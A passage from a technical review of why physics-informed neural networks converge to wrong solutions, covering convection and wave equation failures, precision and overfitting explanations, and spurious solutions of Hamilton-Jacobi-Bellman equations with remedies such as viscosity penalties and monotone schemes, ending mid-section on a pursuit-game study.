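The loss specifies $u$ itself only at the initial time. Daw, Bu and colleagues (2022) proposed in *Mitigating Propagation Failures in Physics-informed Neural Networks using Retain-Resample-Release (R3) Sampling* that correct values have to spread from there into the interior during training. Interior points may settle on a trivial solution such as zero before the correct values arrive, and then pull their neighbours towards it. A narrow band of high residual forms where the correct and trivial regions meet, and it stops the correct values from spreading further.

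To test this, Daw and colleagues compared $\beta=10$ with $\beta=50$. At $\beta=10$ the residual loss and the error fell together, but at $\beta=50$ the loss fell steadily while the error stayed flat. The distribution of residuals also became extremely skewed at $\beta=50$, with very high values concentrated in one corner of the domain, so the failure was visible in the largest residuals but not in the training loss.

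The proposed remedy, R3 sampling, keeps collocation points where the residual is high and redraws the others at random. It reached the correct solution with fewer points than competing methods. This does not prove the propagation account, because redrawing the points also makes it harder for a network to satisfy the equation only at fixed locations. *On the Role of Fixed Points of Dynamical Systems* (2022) mentions other remedies, which initialise the network so that its output before training is less flat.

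*Curriculum Learning of Physics-Informed Neural Networks based on Spatial Correlation* (2026) reports three types of this failure from later work by Penwarden and colleagues: the interior collapses to near zero, boundary information never reaches the interior, or parts of the interior take on a wrong form.

Ma, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *ProPINN*, looked for a cause in the network's architecture. They measured the size of the neural tangent kernel $K(x,x')$ for neighbouring points. In a standard PINN on the convection equation, the kernel was smallest where the error first appeared, and it shrank further during training. They prove that weak propagation is equivalent to a small kernel, but this follows almost directly from their definition of propagation and does not establish that a small kernel causes the failure.

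Their experiments are more informative. On the convection equation at $\beta=50$, five architectures that process each point separately had errors between 67% and 117%, while three that combine information from several points, including their own ProPINN, had errors below 3%. On the wave equation, ProPINN was still the most accurate, with an error of 1.6%, but PirateNet, which processes points separately, had an error of 5%, lower than the other two multi-point networks (27% and 35%). The standard PINN again converged to a low training loss, but its error stayed high.

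### Arithmetic that stops the optimiser early

*FP64 is All You Need* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) offers a much simpler explanation. Neural networks usually run in single precision (FP32), which keeps about seven significant digits, compared with about sixteen in double precision (FP64). PyTorch's implementation of the L-BFGS optimiser stops an inner loop when successive updates change too little. Xu and colleagues point out that the threshold, $10^{-7}$, is below the smallest relative change that single precision can register, about $1.2\times10^{-7}$. Rounding can therefore make a useful step look like no change, so the optimiser stops too soon.

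Xu and colleagues trained 2,000 networks from different random starting points in single precision at $\beta=50$, and all of them failed. They then continued training a stalled network in double precision for 2,000 iterations. The loss fell only slightly and never rose, but the error dropped steeply, so for at least that network, no barrier in the loss landscape stood between it and the true solution. They concluded that successful networks also pass through a failure stage, and that harder equations make this stage longer.

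With a standard architecture and a grid of 10,201 points, the average results were:

| Equation | Precision | Training loss | Relative error |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Convection | Single | 0.0133 | 69% |
| Convection | Double | 0.000005 | 0.6% |
| Wave | Single | 0.0174 | 27% |
| Wave | Double | 0.00004 | 0.8% |

The failed convection networks here had a training loss about 2,700 times higher than the successful ones, although descriptions of PINN failures often call the loss "near zero". Only someone who knew how low the loss could go would have recognised this as a warning.

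The residual at points not used in training would probably have been a clearer warning. The failed convection networks had a root-mean-square error of 76%. If they had met the initial and boundary conditions exactly, the stability bound would imply a mean squared residual of at least 0.58 over the whole domain, which is 44 times the training loss. Boundary errors may account for part of this gap, but the gap suggests that the residual was much larger between the training points than at them, even on a dense grid.

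### Overfitting to the collocation points

Andersen and Matsubara (2026), in *PINNs Failure Modes are Overfitting*, compared the loss on the training points with the loss on a separate set that included 10,000 random points in the domain. They had not seen this comparison in earlier work on PINNs. When a convection network failed at $\beta=50$ in single precision, its training loss fell while its loss on the separate set stayed high. Plots of the residual showed dips at the collocation points and much larger values between them, so the optimisation had worked on the training points, but there were too few of them.

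Andersen and Matsubara then tested whether double precision was enough. Xu and colleagues had solved the wave equation in double precision with 10,201 grid points. When Andersen and Matsubara reduced the grid to 144 points, the double-precision network failed. The same run succeeded when they added a *regulariser*, a penalty that discourages overfitting. Regularisation also fixed the single-precision failure on the convection equation, so double precision was neither sufficient nor necessary.

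The preferred regulariser, double PINN, penalises the slope of the residual at each collocation point as well as its size. This raises the loss when the residual is zero at the point but rises steeply on either side. An ordinary penalty on large weights worked too, but more slowly. A penalty on the weights' absolute values prevented the overfitting but left a large error. None of these penalties is guaranteed to work. For example, if $\varphi$ in the strip example is flat enough at the grid rows, the slope penalty is also zero.

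Double PINN with double precision reached an error of 0.0005% on the convection equation using 800 points in total, including those for the initial and boundary conditions. It reached 0.04% on the wave equation using 444 points.

A single-precision network also did badly on the Allen-Cahn equation, which describes how a mixture separates into two phases. Its losses on training and fresh points moved together, so overfitting was not the cause. Double precision fixed the problem without a regulariser. Late in the double-precision training, the loss on fresh points began to rise, and adding the regulariser improved the result further.

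The overfitting and precision explanations are compatible. A run on 144 points shows that double precision still needs enough data. It does not show that overfitting caused the single-precision failures on a grid 70 times larger. Stopping training too early can leave a network in a bad state on a dense grid, and a sparse grid can make that state a minimum of the training loss.

### Controlled tests of the remedies

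Most of these studies used different networks, grids and training schedules. In August 2026 He and Yuan reported tests comparing two of the remedies, double precision and PINNMamba, under matched conditions. PINNMamba combines a *state-space model*, a network that processes several successive times together, with an *alignment* penalty, which makes overlapping sequences agree in their predictions for the same point.

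The main study comprised 144 runs, and a separate one added 85. Each comparison used the same equation, collocation grid, training budget, optimiser settings and random seeds. The runs varied in precision, architecture, weight on alignment and stopping tolerance. A run counted as a success if its relative error was below 5%. This threshold was preregistered, though some runs came before the registration and others were later follow-ups.

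The table gives their errors on the convection equation at $\beta=50$, with a count at a looser threshold of 10% added:

| Network | Precision | Relative error for each seed | Below 5% | Below 10% |
|---|---|---|---:|---:|
| Standard | Single | 1.005, 0.896, 0.806, 0.914, 0.800 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Standard | Double | 0.080, 0.738, 0.077, 0.045, 0.052 | 1 of 5 | 4 of 5 |
| State-space, no alignment | Single | 2.027, 1.361, 1.188, 1.327, 1.372 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
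| State-space, no alignment | Double | 1.312, 1.400, 1.298, 1.238, 1.326 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| State-space with alignment | Single | 0.011, 0.0498, 0.549, 0.386, 0.904 | 2 of 5 | 2 of 5 |
| State-space with alignment | Double | 0.006, 1.287, 0.005, 0.168, 0.026 | 3 of 5 | 3 of 5 |

The new architecture did not help on its own. Alignment helped, but only with a large weight. In a separate single-precision sweep, weights up to 300 produced no successes, while a weight of 1,000 produced two out of five and 3,000 produced three.

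He and Yuan conclude that higher precision alone rarely turns a failure on this equation into a success, but this conclusion depends heavily on the 5% error threshold. Double precision cut the standard network's error from at least 80% to 8% or less on four of the five seeds, and at a threshold of 10% it would have been the most reliable remedy in the table. Alignment gave the most accurate solutions when it worked, but it left some runs with errors near or above 100%.

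Double precision also did not help consistently across seeds. With alignment, it reduced one seed's error from 55% to 0.5% but raised another's from 5% to 129%. On the wave equation, the standard network succeeded on four of ten seeds in single precision and six of ten in double. Three seeds succeeded only in single precision and five only in double, so the difference could easily be due to chance.

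The stopping tolerance also mattered when He and Yuan varied it in a different training loop, which called L-BFGS 1,000 times with a short inner loop each time. At a tolerance of $10^{-7}$, the median convection error was about 100% in both precisions. Tightening it to $10^{-9}$ lowered the median to 72% in single precision and 31% in double, but the number of successes stayed at one in five. The double-precision runs took about 21 times as long. Tightening it further to $10^{-11}$ brought no improvement.

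Both remedies therefore remain viable, though neither is as dependable as its original paper suggested. Results also depend on the training set-up. PINNsFormer, one of the multi-point networks, had an error of about 2% on the convection equation in Ma and colleagues' tests, but above 97% on every seed in He and Yuan's. He and Yuan did not test regularisation or measure the residual on fresh points, so their study does not show how many of the failures were due to overfitting.

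### Fresh points in value function training

Measuring a value function's residual on fresh points does not require the true values, and it helps to identify the problem. If the training loss is low but the residual on fresh points is high, the remedy is more collocation points, redrawn points or regularisation. If both stay high, the more likely causes are the optimiser, its stopping rule or numerical precision, although slow learning of high frequencies can have the same effect.

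The fresh sample has to be large, and its largest residuals matter as much as its mean, because a narrow strip of high residuals can separate correct values from a large region of wrong ones. There is no fixed threshold for a low residual unless a stability bound is available. For the convection equation with exact initial and boundary conditions, a mean squared residual of 0.0001 over the domain guarantees a relative error of at most 1%. It is also worth repeating the training with several seeds, since one successful run is weak evidence that the next will succeed.

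Each condition on the solution needs its own check. In *Inverted model selection in physics-informed neural networks*, Musah (2026) compared 64 pairs of solvers on other constrained equations. In 53 pairs, the solver with the lower residual on held-out points violated another required relation. For a value function, the most important conditions are the final or boundary values.

Sampling fresh points works on the convection equation because a wrong function that fits the initial data must violate the equation over a region that random points can land in. It can fail on deterministic control problems, because many wrong functions may satisfy their equations everywhere except at isolated kinks.

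## A control problem on a line with many zero-residual solutions

An agent at a point $x$ between $-1$ and $1$ can move left or right at speed up to 1 and has to leave the interval as soon as possible. The true value function is the shortest exit time, which equals the distance to the nearer end, $V(x)=1-|x|$. Even in this simple problem, a function can satisfy the HJB equation almost everywhere and still be badly wrong.

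The HJB equation here is $\min_{|u|\le 1}\{1+u\,V'(x)\}=0$. The best control moves downhill at full speed, so $u\,V'=-|V'|$ and the equation becomes

$$|V'(x)|=1,\qquad V(-1)=V(1)=0.$$

The slope must be $1$ or $-1$ wherever it exists. The true value function satisfies this everywhere except at its peak in the centre. But so does

$$\tilde V(x)=\min(1-|x|,\;|x|)$$

except at three points. It equals the true value function in the outer half of the interval, but at $x=\pm\tfrac12$ it folds over and descends to a valley at the centre. There it has the value 0, although the true exit time is 1.

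The control error is worse than the value error. An agent that starts at $x=0.3$ and moves downhill on $\tilde V$ goes to the centre and stays there, so it never leaves the interval.

Any zigzag with slopes of $1$ and $-1$ that is zero at both ends has the same property. For example, a sawtooth with 100 teeth of height 0.01 gives exit times of at most 0.01. The function $|x|-1$ also satisfies the equation, but gives negative exit times. These are all *almost-everywhere solutions*, meaning continuous functions that satisfy the equation except on a set of measure zero (here, a finite set of points). The true value function is the largest of them, because a function that is zero at the ends and never steeper than 1 cannot rise above $1-|x|$. However, the residual loss does not favour larger functions.

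### The cost of rounding a kink

A network with smooth activation functions rounds each kink over some width $w$. Suppose the slope changes linearly from $-1$ to $1$ across this strip. At a distance $s$ from the middle, the slope is $2s/w$ and the residual is $2|s|/w-1$. The integrated squared residual is then

$$\int_{-w/2}^{w/2}\Big(1-\frac{2|s|}{w}\Big)^2ds=\frac{w}{3}.$$

A rounded peak adds as much to the residual loss as a rounded valley. The rounded true function has one kink and a total loss of $w/3$, while the rounded folded function has three kinks and a total loss of $w$. Both losses go to zero as the network makes the kinks sharper, but the folded function's value error at the centre stays close to 1.

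The loss can be lower for a folded function than for the true one. With $w=0.001$, the true function has an integrated squared residual of 0.00033, while a folded function with sharper corners, $w=0.0002$, has one of 0.0002.

For the convection equation, narrowing the strip between correct and wrong values increased the integrated squared residual. In this problem, only the slope changes across a strip, so the magnitude of the residual never exceeds 1, however narrow the strip is.

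Fresh test points therefore help much less. Of 10,000 random points, about five fall in each strip of width 0.001, and some of these will have residuals close to $-1$. But the correct network also has such points at its rounded peak, because any differentiable function that is zero at both ends must be flat somewhere in between, where its residual is $-1$. The size of the largest residual does not separate the two functions, so a useful test has to distinguish peaks from valleys.

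### Viscosity solutions and semiconcavity

The theory of viscosity solutions makes this distinction without needing a slope at the kink. It replaces the missing slope with the slopes of smooth *test functions* that touch $V$ there. Golpashin, Puthumanaillam and colleagues (2026), in *Viscosity-Informed Generative Actor-Critic for High-Dimensional Stochastic Optimal Control*, give the standard definition. For the exit problem, it places two conditions on a continuous function $V$:

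- wherever a smooth function $\varphi$ touches $V$ from above, $|\varphi'|\le 1$;
- wherever a smooth function $\varphi$ touches $V$ from below, $|\varphi'|\ge 1$.

Where $V$ is differentiable, a test function that touches it must have the same slope at that point, so the conditions together give $|V'|=1$. The conditions differ from this equation only at kinks.

At the peak of $1-|x|$, test functions can touch from above with any slope between $-1$ and $1$, and all of these satisfy the first condition. No smooth function can touch the peak from below, because it would need a slope of at least 1 on the left and at most $-1$ on the right. The second condition therefore holds, and the true value function satisfies both.

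The constant function $\varphi=0$ touches $\tilde V$ from below at its valley. The slope of $\varphi$ is 0, which violates the second condition, so $\tilde V$ is not a viscosity solution. If $\tilde V$ were the true remaining time, it would fall by one second per second along the best path, but every move from the valley raises it.

This is enough to pick out the true function from all the zigzags. A zigzag with no valleys can only rise and then fall. Since it starts and ends at zero with slopes of $1$ and $-1$, it must turn at the centre.

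The direction of the two inequalities depends on the sign of the equation. Bokanowski, Esteve-Yagüe and Tsai (2026), in *Solving Hamilton-Jacobi equations by residual minimization of monotone finite-difference discretizations*, point out that the viscosity solution of $|V'|-1=0$ is the distance to the boundary, while that of $1-|V'|=0$ is the negative of that distance. Squaring the residual removes the sign, so an ordinary residual loss is the same for both equations and cannot favor either solution.

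*Semiconcavity* is a related property that is easier to test numerically. A function is semiconcave if there is a constant $C$ such that

$$V(x+\delta)-2V(x)+V(x-\delta)\le C\delta^2$$

for all $x$ and $\delta$. This limits upward curvature but not downward curvature. At a peak of slope 1 the left-hand side is $-2\delta$, so the inequality holds. At a valley it is $2\delta$, which exceeds $C\delta^2$ once $\delta$ is less than $2/C$.

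If an equation is convex in the slope, a semiconcave function that satisfies it almost everywhere is a viscosity solution. Any slope a test function can have at a peak is an average of the surrounding slopes, so by convexity it also satisfies the required inequality. Deterministic control problems that minimise a cost lead to convex equations, but games between opposing players may not.

The test has two limits in practice. First, a smooth network always satisfies the inequality for some $C$, so the test needs a threshold. A valley rounded over width $w$ has curvature $2/w$, or 2,000 for $w=0.001$, which is usually easy to detect, so trained networks can be checked, as in 120 training runs on a pursuit game. Second, a true value function can also have valleys, for instance when the final cost has one.

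### Early experience with neural HJB solvers

Researchers noticed the problem well before the term "PINN" existed. Munos, Baird and Moore (1999), in *Gradient Descent Approaches to Neural-Net-Based Solutions of the Hamilton-Jacobi-Bellman Equation*, derived a gradient descent rule for the HJB residual and applied it to the car-on-the-hill task. The state is the car's position and speed, and the goal is to reach the top of a hill as slowly as possible. Both the learned value function and the resulting controls were poor. They attributed this to the equation's many almost-everywhere solutions, one of which the network had presumably converged to, and illustrated the problem with a one-dimensional example.

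Their explanation is possible, but the car task has another difficulty. *Least Squares Solutions of the HJB Equation With Neural Network Value-Function Approximators* (Tassa and Erez, 2007) reports that the task's value function jumps along one curve and has a kink along another. When Tassa and Erez minimised the residual directly, oscillations near the jump sometimes grew into a false bump elsewhere. Some of the 1999 error may have come from fitting a discontinuous function with a smooth network.

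Tassa and Erez also found a false solution with no kink at all. The simplest version of their example has the dynamics $\dot x=u$ and a running cost of $x^2+u^2$ over an unlimited time. The HJB equation is then

$$x^2-\tfrac14V'(x)^2=0,\qquad V(0)=0,$$

and both $V=x^2$ and $V=-x^2$ satisfy it exactly. The first is the true value function. The second gives negative costs, and its control, $u=x$, drives the state away from zero. Since both functions are smooth, both also pass the test-function conditions. The viscosity definition guarantees a unique solution only with suitable boundary or growth conditions, and $V(0)=0$ is not enough here. Requiring $V\ge0$ settles the matter.

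Their own test used two masses connected by springs, with four state variables and a network of 93 weights. Of three sample runs that minimised the residual directly, the first reached the true quadratic function, another reached the false one, and the remaining run reached neither.

Tassa and Erez proposed two safeguards, both of which start with an easier problem and gradually change it into the real one:

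- **A longer horizon.** Training starts with heavy discounting, so that the value function is almost the same as the immediate cost, and then extends the horizon in small steps. On the spring problem the network then always reached the true solution, because it started from a positive function and followed it.
- **Less noise.** Training adds a second-derivative term to the equation, as if the system were noisy, and slowly reduces it. This smooths the value function during the early stages.

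The car experiment used only the second safeguard, because a discontinuous reward made the short-horizon problem harder. A network with 800 weights performed comparably to a nearly optimal grid solution with 66,000 parameters, and apparently much better than the 1999 network. The smoothed value function had less than a tenth of the residual of the final sharp one. Stopping at the lowest residual would therefore have kept the smoothed function, whose controls can switch in the wrong place.

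Neither safeguard is guaranteed to work. On the exit problem, the solution with a small noise term approaches $1-|x|$ as the noise goes to zero, but the network has to stay close to that solution at every step.

### Monotone finite differences

Grid methods can build the choice of solution into the residual. *A Study of Reinforcement Learning in the Continuous Case* (Munos, 2000) proves a convergence theorem for reinforcement learning with finite-difference and finite-element discretisations. Recent work combines such discretisations with neural networks.

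Divide the interval into points with spacing $h$ and write $V_i$ for the value at point $i$. The *upwind* residual is

$$R_i=\max\Big(\frac{V_i-V_{i-1}}{h},\;\frac{V_i-V_{i+1}}{h},\;0\Big)-1.$$

This residual uses the steepest descent from point $i$ to a neighbour instead of the size of the slope. Setting it to zero gives $V_i=h+\min(V_{i-1},V_{i+1})$, which is the corridor rule with a step cost of $h$.

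At the peak of the true function, both neighbours are lower by $h$, so the residual is 0. At the valley of the folded function, both neighbours are higher. The maximum is then 0 and the residual is $-1$. With $h=0.1$ there are 19 interior points, and the folded function violates the equation only at the centre. The table compares the losses with those of the ordinary residual when every kink has a width of $w=0.01$:

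| Function | Mean squared ordinary residual | Mean squared upwind residual |
|---|---:|---:|
| True, $1-\lvert x\rvert$ | 0.0017 | 0 |
| Folded, $\min(1-\lvert x\rvert,\lvert x\rvert)$ | 0.0050 | 0.053 |

The improvement comes from the fixed spacing. A network can shrink $w$ until a false valley adds almost nothing to the ordinary loss, but it cannot change $h$. The user still has to choose $h$ carefully, because the upwind penalty is roughly $h/2$, which is only 0.005 at $h=0.01$.

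The scheme is *monotone*, meaning that raising a neighbour's value never raises the residual at point $i$. The ordinary residual lacks this property. Bokanowski and colleagues rely on a theorem by Barles and Souganidis, which states that the solutions of monotone, stable and consistent schemes converge to the viscosity solution as the grid becomes finer, provided the equation has a comparison principle.

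Training can stop at a wrong function even when the loss is higher there than at the correct one. On the exit problem, the folded function is a local minimum of the upwind loss. At the valley, the largest of the three terms in the maximum is the constant 0, and it remains the largest under small changes to $V$. The residual there stays at $-1$, so its gradient is zero. All the other residuals are already zero, so gradient descent on the grid values would stop at the folded function with a clearly nonzero loss.

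Bokanowski and colleagues prove that, under stronger conditions, every critical point of the discrete loss, meaning every point where its gradient vanishes, solves the scheme exactly. The scheme must be monotone and either *proper* or *uniformly elliptic*. In a proper scheme, raising the value at a point while keeping the differences to its neighbours the same raises the residual there at least at a fixed rate $\lambda$. In a uniformly elliptic scheme, the residual responds to every neighbouring difference at least at a fixed rate, and a chain of neighbours connects every point to the boundary. The plain upwind scheme for the exit problem has neither property.

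A change of variable repairs this. With $v=1-e^{-V}$, called the Kruzhkov transform, the equation becomes

$$|v'|+v-1=0,\qquad v(-1)=v(1)=0,$$

which is the same exit problem with discounting. Its upwind scheme is proper with $\lambda=1$. At the false valley $v$ is 0 and the residual is still $-1$, but now the residual depends on $v$ itself, so gradient descent raises the value at the centre.

For proper schemes, the largest error relative to the scheme's exact solution is at most the largest residual divided by $\lambda$ or the largest boundary error, whichever is greater. This bound is less useful for long exit times because the transform squeezes them together. Exit times of 10 and 11 differ by only 0.00003 after the transform, so a tiny error in $v$ can mean a large error in $V$.

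Another option is the Lax-Friedrichs scheme, which takes the slope from the two neighbours and adds a small amount of artificial smoothing. For the exit problem, its residual can be close to 0 at the peak and close to $-2$ at the valley. The scheme is uniformly elliptic, so the theorem on critical points applies directly.

The theorem applies to a loss whose variables are the grid values. A network changes many of these values at once through shared weights, which can create critical points that the original loss does not have. The theorem therefore rules out one source of false solutions but does not guarantee that training a network will succeed.

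Fine grids also make the loss harder to minimise. Bokanowski and colleagues begin with a coarse grid, strong smoothing and strong damping (a larger $\lambda$), then refine the grid and reduce the smoothing and damping in stages. Unlike a grid method, the network needs no interpolation between stages because it is defined at every point. They tested the approach on distance problems, moving fronts and a stochastic game, in up to eight dimensions.

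### A false corner in a trained network

Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Monotone Neural Policy Iteration for High-Dimensional First-Order Hamilton-Jacobi-Bellman Equations*, compared the two kinds of residual on another problem on a line. An agent moves at a speed of up to 1 for a remaining time $\tau$, then pays its distance from the origin. The equation and the true value function are

$$\partial_\tau V+|\partial_xV|=0,\quad V(0,x)=|x|,\qquad V(\tau,x)=\max(|x|-\tau,\,0).$$

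The function $|x|-\tau$ also satisfies the equation, except at $x=0$. With half a unit of time remaining, it gives a cost of $-0.5$ at the origin, although no cost can be negative.

All nine networks trained on the ordinary residual (three seeds for each of three sampling schemes) converged to this false function. The final loss was $3\times10^{-8}$, but the value error was 0.5. The largest residual on the validation points was only 0.001.

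These runs do not show how often training fails in general. Each network had the form $|x|+\tau F(\tau,x)$, which meets the initial condition exactly but also makes the false function very easy to learn, since $F=-1$ is enough. This form also has an exact corner at the origin, so there is no rounded strip where a sampled point could land. As Kim and colleagues acknowledge, the test isolates whether the error can be detected from the residual.

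Their alternative is a *shifted* residual, which evaluates the network at $x$ and at $x\pm h$ and includes a little artificial smoothing. With $h=0.01$, the false function has a shifted residual of about 2 in size at the origin. Training on the shifted residual gave these results:

| Placement of training points | Largest value error | Final loss |
|---|---:|---:|
| Uniform | 0.493 | 0.006 |
| Concentrated at the kink | 0.41–0.44 | 0.035 |
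| 30% within $3h$ of the kink | 0.070–0.096 | 0.003 |

The better residual hardly helped with uniform sampling, because the violation occupies a band of width $2h$, which is 0.5% of the sampled interval. The false function's squared shifted residual averages about 0.0067 over the interval. The final loss was 0.006, so training had barely moved away from that function.

Placing extra points at the kink requires knowing where it is. Kim and colleagues therefore also tried adaptive refinement, which repeatedly ranks 65,536 candidate points by residual and keeps 512 for further training. With the shifted residual, 77% of the first set of new points fell within $3h$ of the kink, and the final error was 0.044. With the ordinary residual, 0.4% fell there, less than the 1.5% expected from uniform sampling, and the error remained 0.500. Adding points where the residual is high fails here unless the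 residual is high at the false corner, although it is a sensible remedy for the convection equation.

Some of the remaining error comes from the scheme itself, which blurs kinks. In grid calculations on the same problem, this error shrank roughly in proportion to $\sqrt h$.

Kim and colleagues also prove a bound on the value error relative to the exact solution of the shifted equation. Over a time horizon $T$, and apart from a small term for the edges of the domain,

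$$\text{largest value error}\;\le\;\text{largest initial error}+T\times\text{largest shifted residual}.$$

For the false function, the right-hand side is $0+0.5\times2=1$, which is consistent with the function's actual error of about 0.5. The bound needs the largest residual anywhere in the domain, not an average or the largest value in a sample. A sample is enough only if the residual cannot change quickly between the sampled points, and covering the domain densely becomes impractical in high dimensions. Kim and colleagues verified the bound rigorously for one small network with 25 parameters and a prescribed dependence on $x$. The bound guaranteed an error below 0.000069, and the actual error was below 0.000009.

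A shifted residual in $d$ dimensions takes $2d+1$ network evaluations per point: 3 on a line, 17 in eight dimensions and 2,049 in 1,024 dimensions. Kim and colleagues reached 1,024 dimensions with networks designed for systems in which each variable interacts only with its neighbours, where most of this computation is unnecessary. On a problem with linear dynamics and quadratic costs in 1,024 dimensions, one of these networks had a relative error of at most 0.16%, compared with 33% in a single run with a general-purpose network.

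Yang and Kim (2026), in *Finite-difference neural policy iteration for high-dimensional degenerate Hamilton–Jacobi equations*, extend the approach to games and to systems in which noise acts in only some directions. With equal training time, their method had a lower mean error than an ordinary PINN at every dimension tested, from 5 to 50. At 50 dimensions, the error was about 40% lower, averaged over three seeds. The comparisons measure accuracy on problems with constructed solutions, so they do not show how often an ordinary PINN would converge to a folded solution in such systems.

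### Convex networks and viscosity penalties

Other methods keep the ordinary derivatives and restrict the shape of the network's output. *PINN-based viscosity solution of HJB equation* (Liu, Ding and colleagues, 2023) proposes either penalising departures from convexity or using a network that is convex by construction. On the problem with the solutions $x^2$ and $-x^2$, favouring convexity correctly excludes $-x^2$.

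Requiring convexity would exclude the true value function on the exit problem. A convex function that is zero at both ends cannot be positive in between, so the only convex almost-everywhere solution is $|x|-1$, which is wrong by 2 at the centre. The theorem that Liu and colleagues use to justify convexity reverses the usual viscosity inequalities for minimum-cost problems, and with that sign $|x|-1$ is the viscosity solution. A concave network would find the right answer here, but value functions in general are neither convex nor concave, so shape restrictions are safe only when the shape is known beforehand.

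Golpashin and colleagues instead turn the test-function conditions into a training penalty. In one dimension, the condition on functions that touch from below works as follows. For a sampled point $x$ and a positive number $M$, find the point $\zeta$ that minimises

$$V(\zeta)+\tfrac12M(x-\zeta)^2.$$

A downward-opening parabola then touches $V$ from below at $\zeta$, with slope $p=M(x-\zeta)$. The exit problem requires $|p|\ge1$, so the penalty is $1-|p|$ whenever that is positive. A second search, with the signs reversed, checks functions that touch from above. In several dimensions, $M$ becomes a matrix, which the method draws at random.

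The search makes isolated valleys much easier to find. For the folded function with $M=4$, the parabola touches exactly at the valley for every sample within 0.25 of the centre, a range that covers a quarter of the interval. Its slope is $4x$, so the penalty is $1-4|x|$. By contrast, the ordinary residual is nonzero only for samples inside the rounded strip.

The penalty, unlike the ordinary residual, also adds no loss when a correct network rounds its true corner into a smooth peak. Parabolas that touch the peak from above have slopes between $-1$ and $1$, which the first condition allows, and the peak curves too sharply for the parabolas below to touch it.

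Solving a minimisation problem for every sample takes a lot of computation, so Golpashin and colleagues train a second network to predict the touching points. A third network chooses the controls, and the value network's loss combines the viscosity penalty with the temporal-difference error. In their experiments, this method reduced measured violations of the viscosity conditions and made the controllers more robust to changes in the dynamics.

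Their theoretical result depends on several assumptions about training and covers only the sampled family of test functions. It also requires discounting or noise in every direction. The exit problem has neither, but the Kruzhkov transform adds discounting. The choice of $M$ also matters. With $M=400$, only parabolas centred at samples within 0.0025 of the valley touch it. With a very small $M$, the parabola is nearly flat and tends to touch the function at its lowest point, so it can miss a false valley higher up.

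## A pursuit game on a torus: 120 training runs

Golpashin and colleagues trained an ordinary PINN on a version of the exit problem from ten random seeds. Six runs converged to a false solution, and five did so with the Kruzhkov-transformed equation. One of the failed runs approached the negative of the true value function while its residual fell to numerical precision. Their own method, which adds a viscosity penalty, found the true function on all ten seeds.

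Jimenez and colleagues studied the question using a pursuit game in one, two and four dimensions, with 120 training runs. They had encountered the problem in a parallel project on the same game, where a value network's residual did not reflect the quality of its values. One common network design failed in all 30 of its runs.

### The game and its value function

A pursuer chases an evader on a flat torus, where anything that leaves through one side re-enters through the opposite side. The torus has side length 2, and its one-dimensional version is a circle. The pursuer moves at speed 1.2 and the evader at speed 1, both in any direction. The game ends when the distance between them falls to 0.08 or the remaining time $\tau$, which is at most 8, runs out.

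Only the evader's position relative to the pursuer matters. Call it $\Delta$, with each coordinate between $-1$ and $1$, and let $d$ be the *geodesic distance*, the length of the shortest path between the players, including paths that wrap around. The value $V(\Delta,\tau)$ is the time until the game ends when the pursuer minimises it and the evader maximises it. With two opposing players, the HJB equation becomes a Hamilton-Jacobi-Isaacs equation:

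$$\partial_\tau V+0.2\,\|\nabla V\|=1,\qquad V=0\ \text{ at }\tau=0\text{ and wherever }d\le 0.08.$$

The factor 0.2 is the difference between the two speeds. The best play is for both players to run along the shortest path, so the gap closes at a rate of 0.2. Outside the *capture set*, where $d\le0.08$, the true value function is

$$V^*(\Delta,\tau)=\min\Big(\tau,\ \frac{d-0.08}{0.2}\Big).$$

The value function is a ramp with slope 5 around the pursuer, rising to a plateau at height $\tau$. An evader at distance 0.5 can survive for 2.1 units of time if the game lasts that long. The function has a concave kink where the ramp meets the plateau and a second one, called the *ridge*, where two or more shortest paths have equal length. It has no valleys outside the capture set.

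A simple way to construct a folded solution is to pretend that the pursuer could also catch the evader at some other point $\Delta_0$, and take the smaller of $V^*$ and $d/0.2$, where $d$ is the distance to $\Delta_0$. The result satisfies the equation almost everywhere and meets both boundary conditions. If $\Delta_0$ is at distance 0.5 from the pursuer, the folded solution is 0 there, while $V^*$ is 2.1.

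### Four ways to describe a position

All four designs used a network with two hidden layers of 128 units. They differed in how the network received the position:

- The *Fourier-feature* network received sines and cosines of each coordinate at eight frequencies, which makes its output periodic automatically.
- The *soft-periodic* network received $\Delta$ itself, and its loss included a penalty for different values on opposite faces of the domain.
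- The *min-of-charts* network used the pursuer's periodic images, the copies of the pursuer that appear when the torus is unrolled. It processed the displacement from each nearby image separately, including its length, and took the smallest output. This takes 2 evaluations on the circle, 4 on the two-dimensional torus and 16 on the four-dimensional one.
- The *geometric* network received only the shortest of these displacements, with its length $d$.

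Jimenez and colleagues trained each design from ten seeds on each of the three domains, for 500,000 steps on the circle and a million on each torus. Each run took 1 to 16 hours. Every step drew 2,048 new interior points, so a run on the circle sampled about a billion. Overfitting to a fixed set of collocation points therefore can't explain the results, though it caused some of the failures on the convection and wave equations.

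The table gives medians over the ten seeds. The loss is computed on a separate set of points, and the value error is the root-mean-square difference from $V^*$. A state counts as correct if its error is below 5% of $V^*$, or below 0.05 where $V^*$ is less than 1.

| Domain | Network | Validation loss (millionths) | Value error | States within 5% |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Circle | Fourier-feature | 150 | 1.36 | 44% |
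| Circle | Soft-periodic | 15 | 0.0087 | 100% |
| Circle | Min-of-charts | 2.2 | 0.0044 | 100% |
| Circle | Geometric | 2.1 | 0.0043 | 100% |
| 2D torus | Fourier-feature | 98 | 1.38 | 33% |
| 2D torus | Soft-periodic | 48 | 0.020 | 100% |
| 2D torus | Min-of-charts | 0.65 | 0.0030 | 100% |
| 2D torus | Geometric | 0.75 | 0.0033 | 100% |
| 4D torus | Fourier-feature | 43 | 2.61 | 16% |
| 4D torus | Soft-periodic | 71 | 0.51 | 69% |
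| 4D torus | Min-of-charts | 0.24 | 0.0087 | 100% |
| 4D torus | Geometric | 0.29 | 0.0089 | 100% |

The Fourier-feature network converged to a folded solution in all 30 runs. Its loss fell by more than two thirds from the circle to the four-dimensional torus while its value error nearly doubled, although part of that increase reflects larger true values. The geometric network found the true value function in all 30 runs. The soft-periodic network succeeded in all 20 runs in one and two dimensions and failed in all ten in four dimensions. Jimenez and colleagues count 27 successes for the min-of-charts network.

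### How folds form and why they stay

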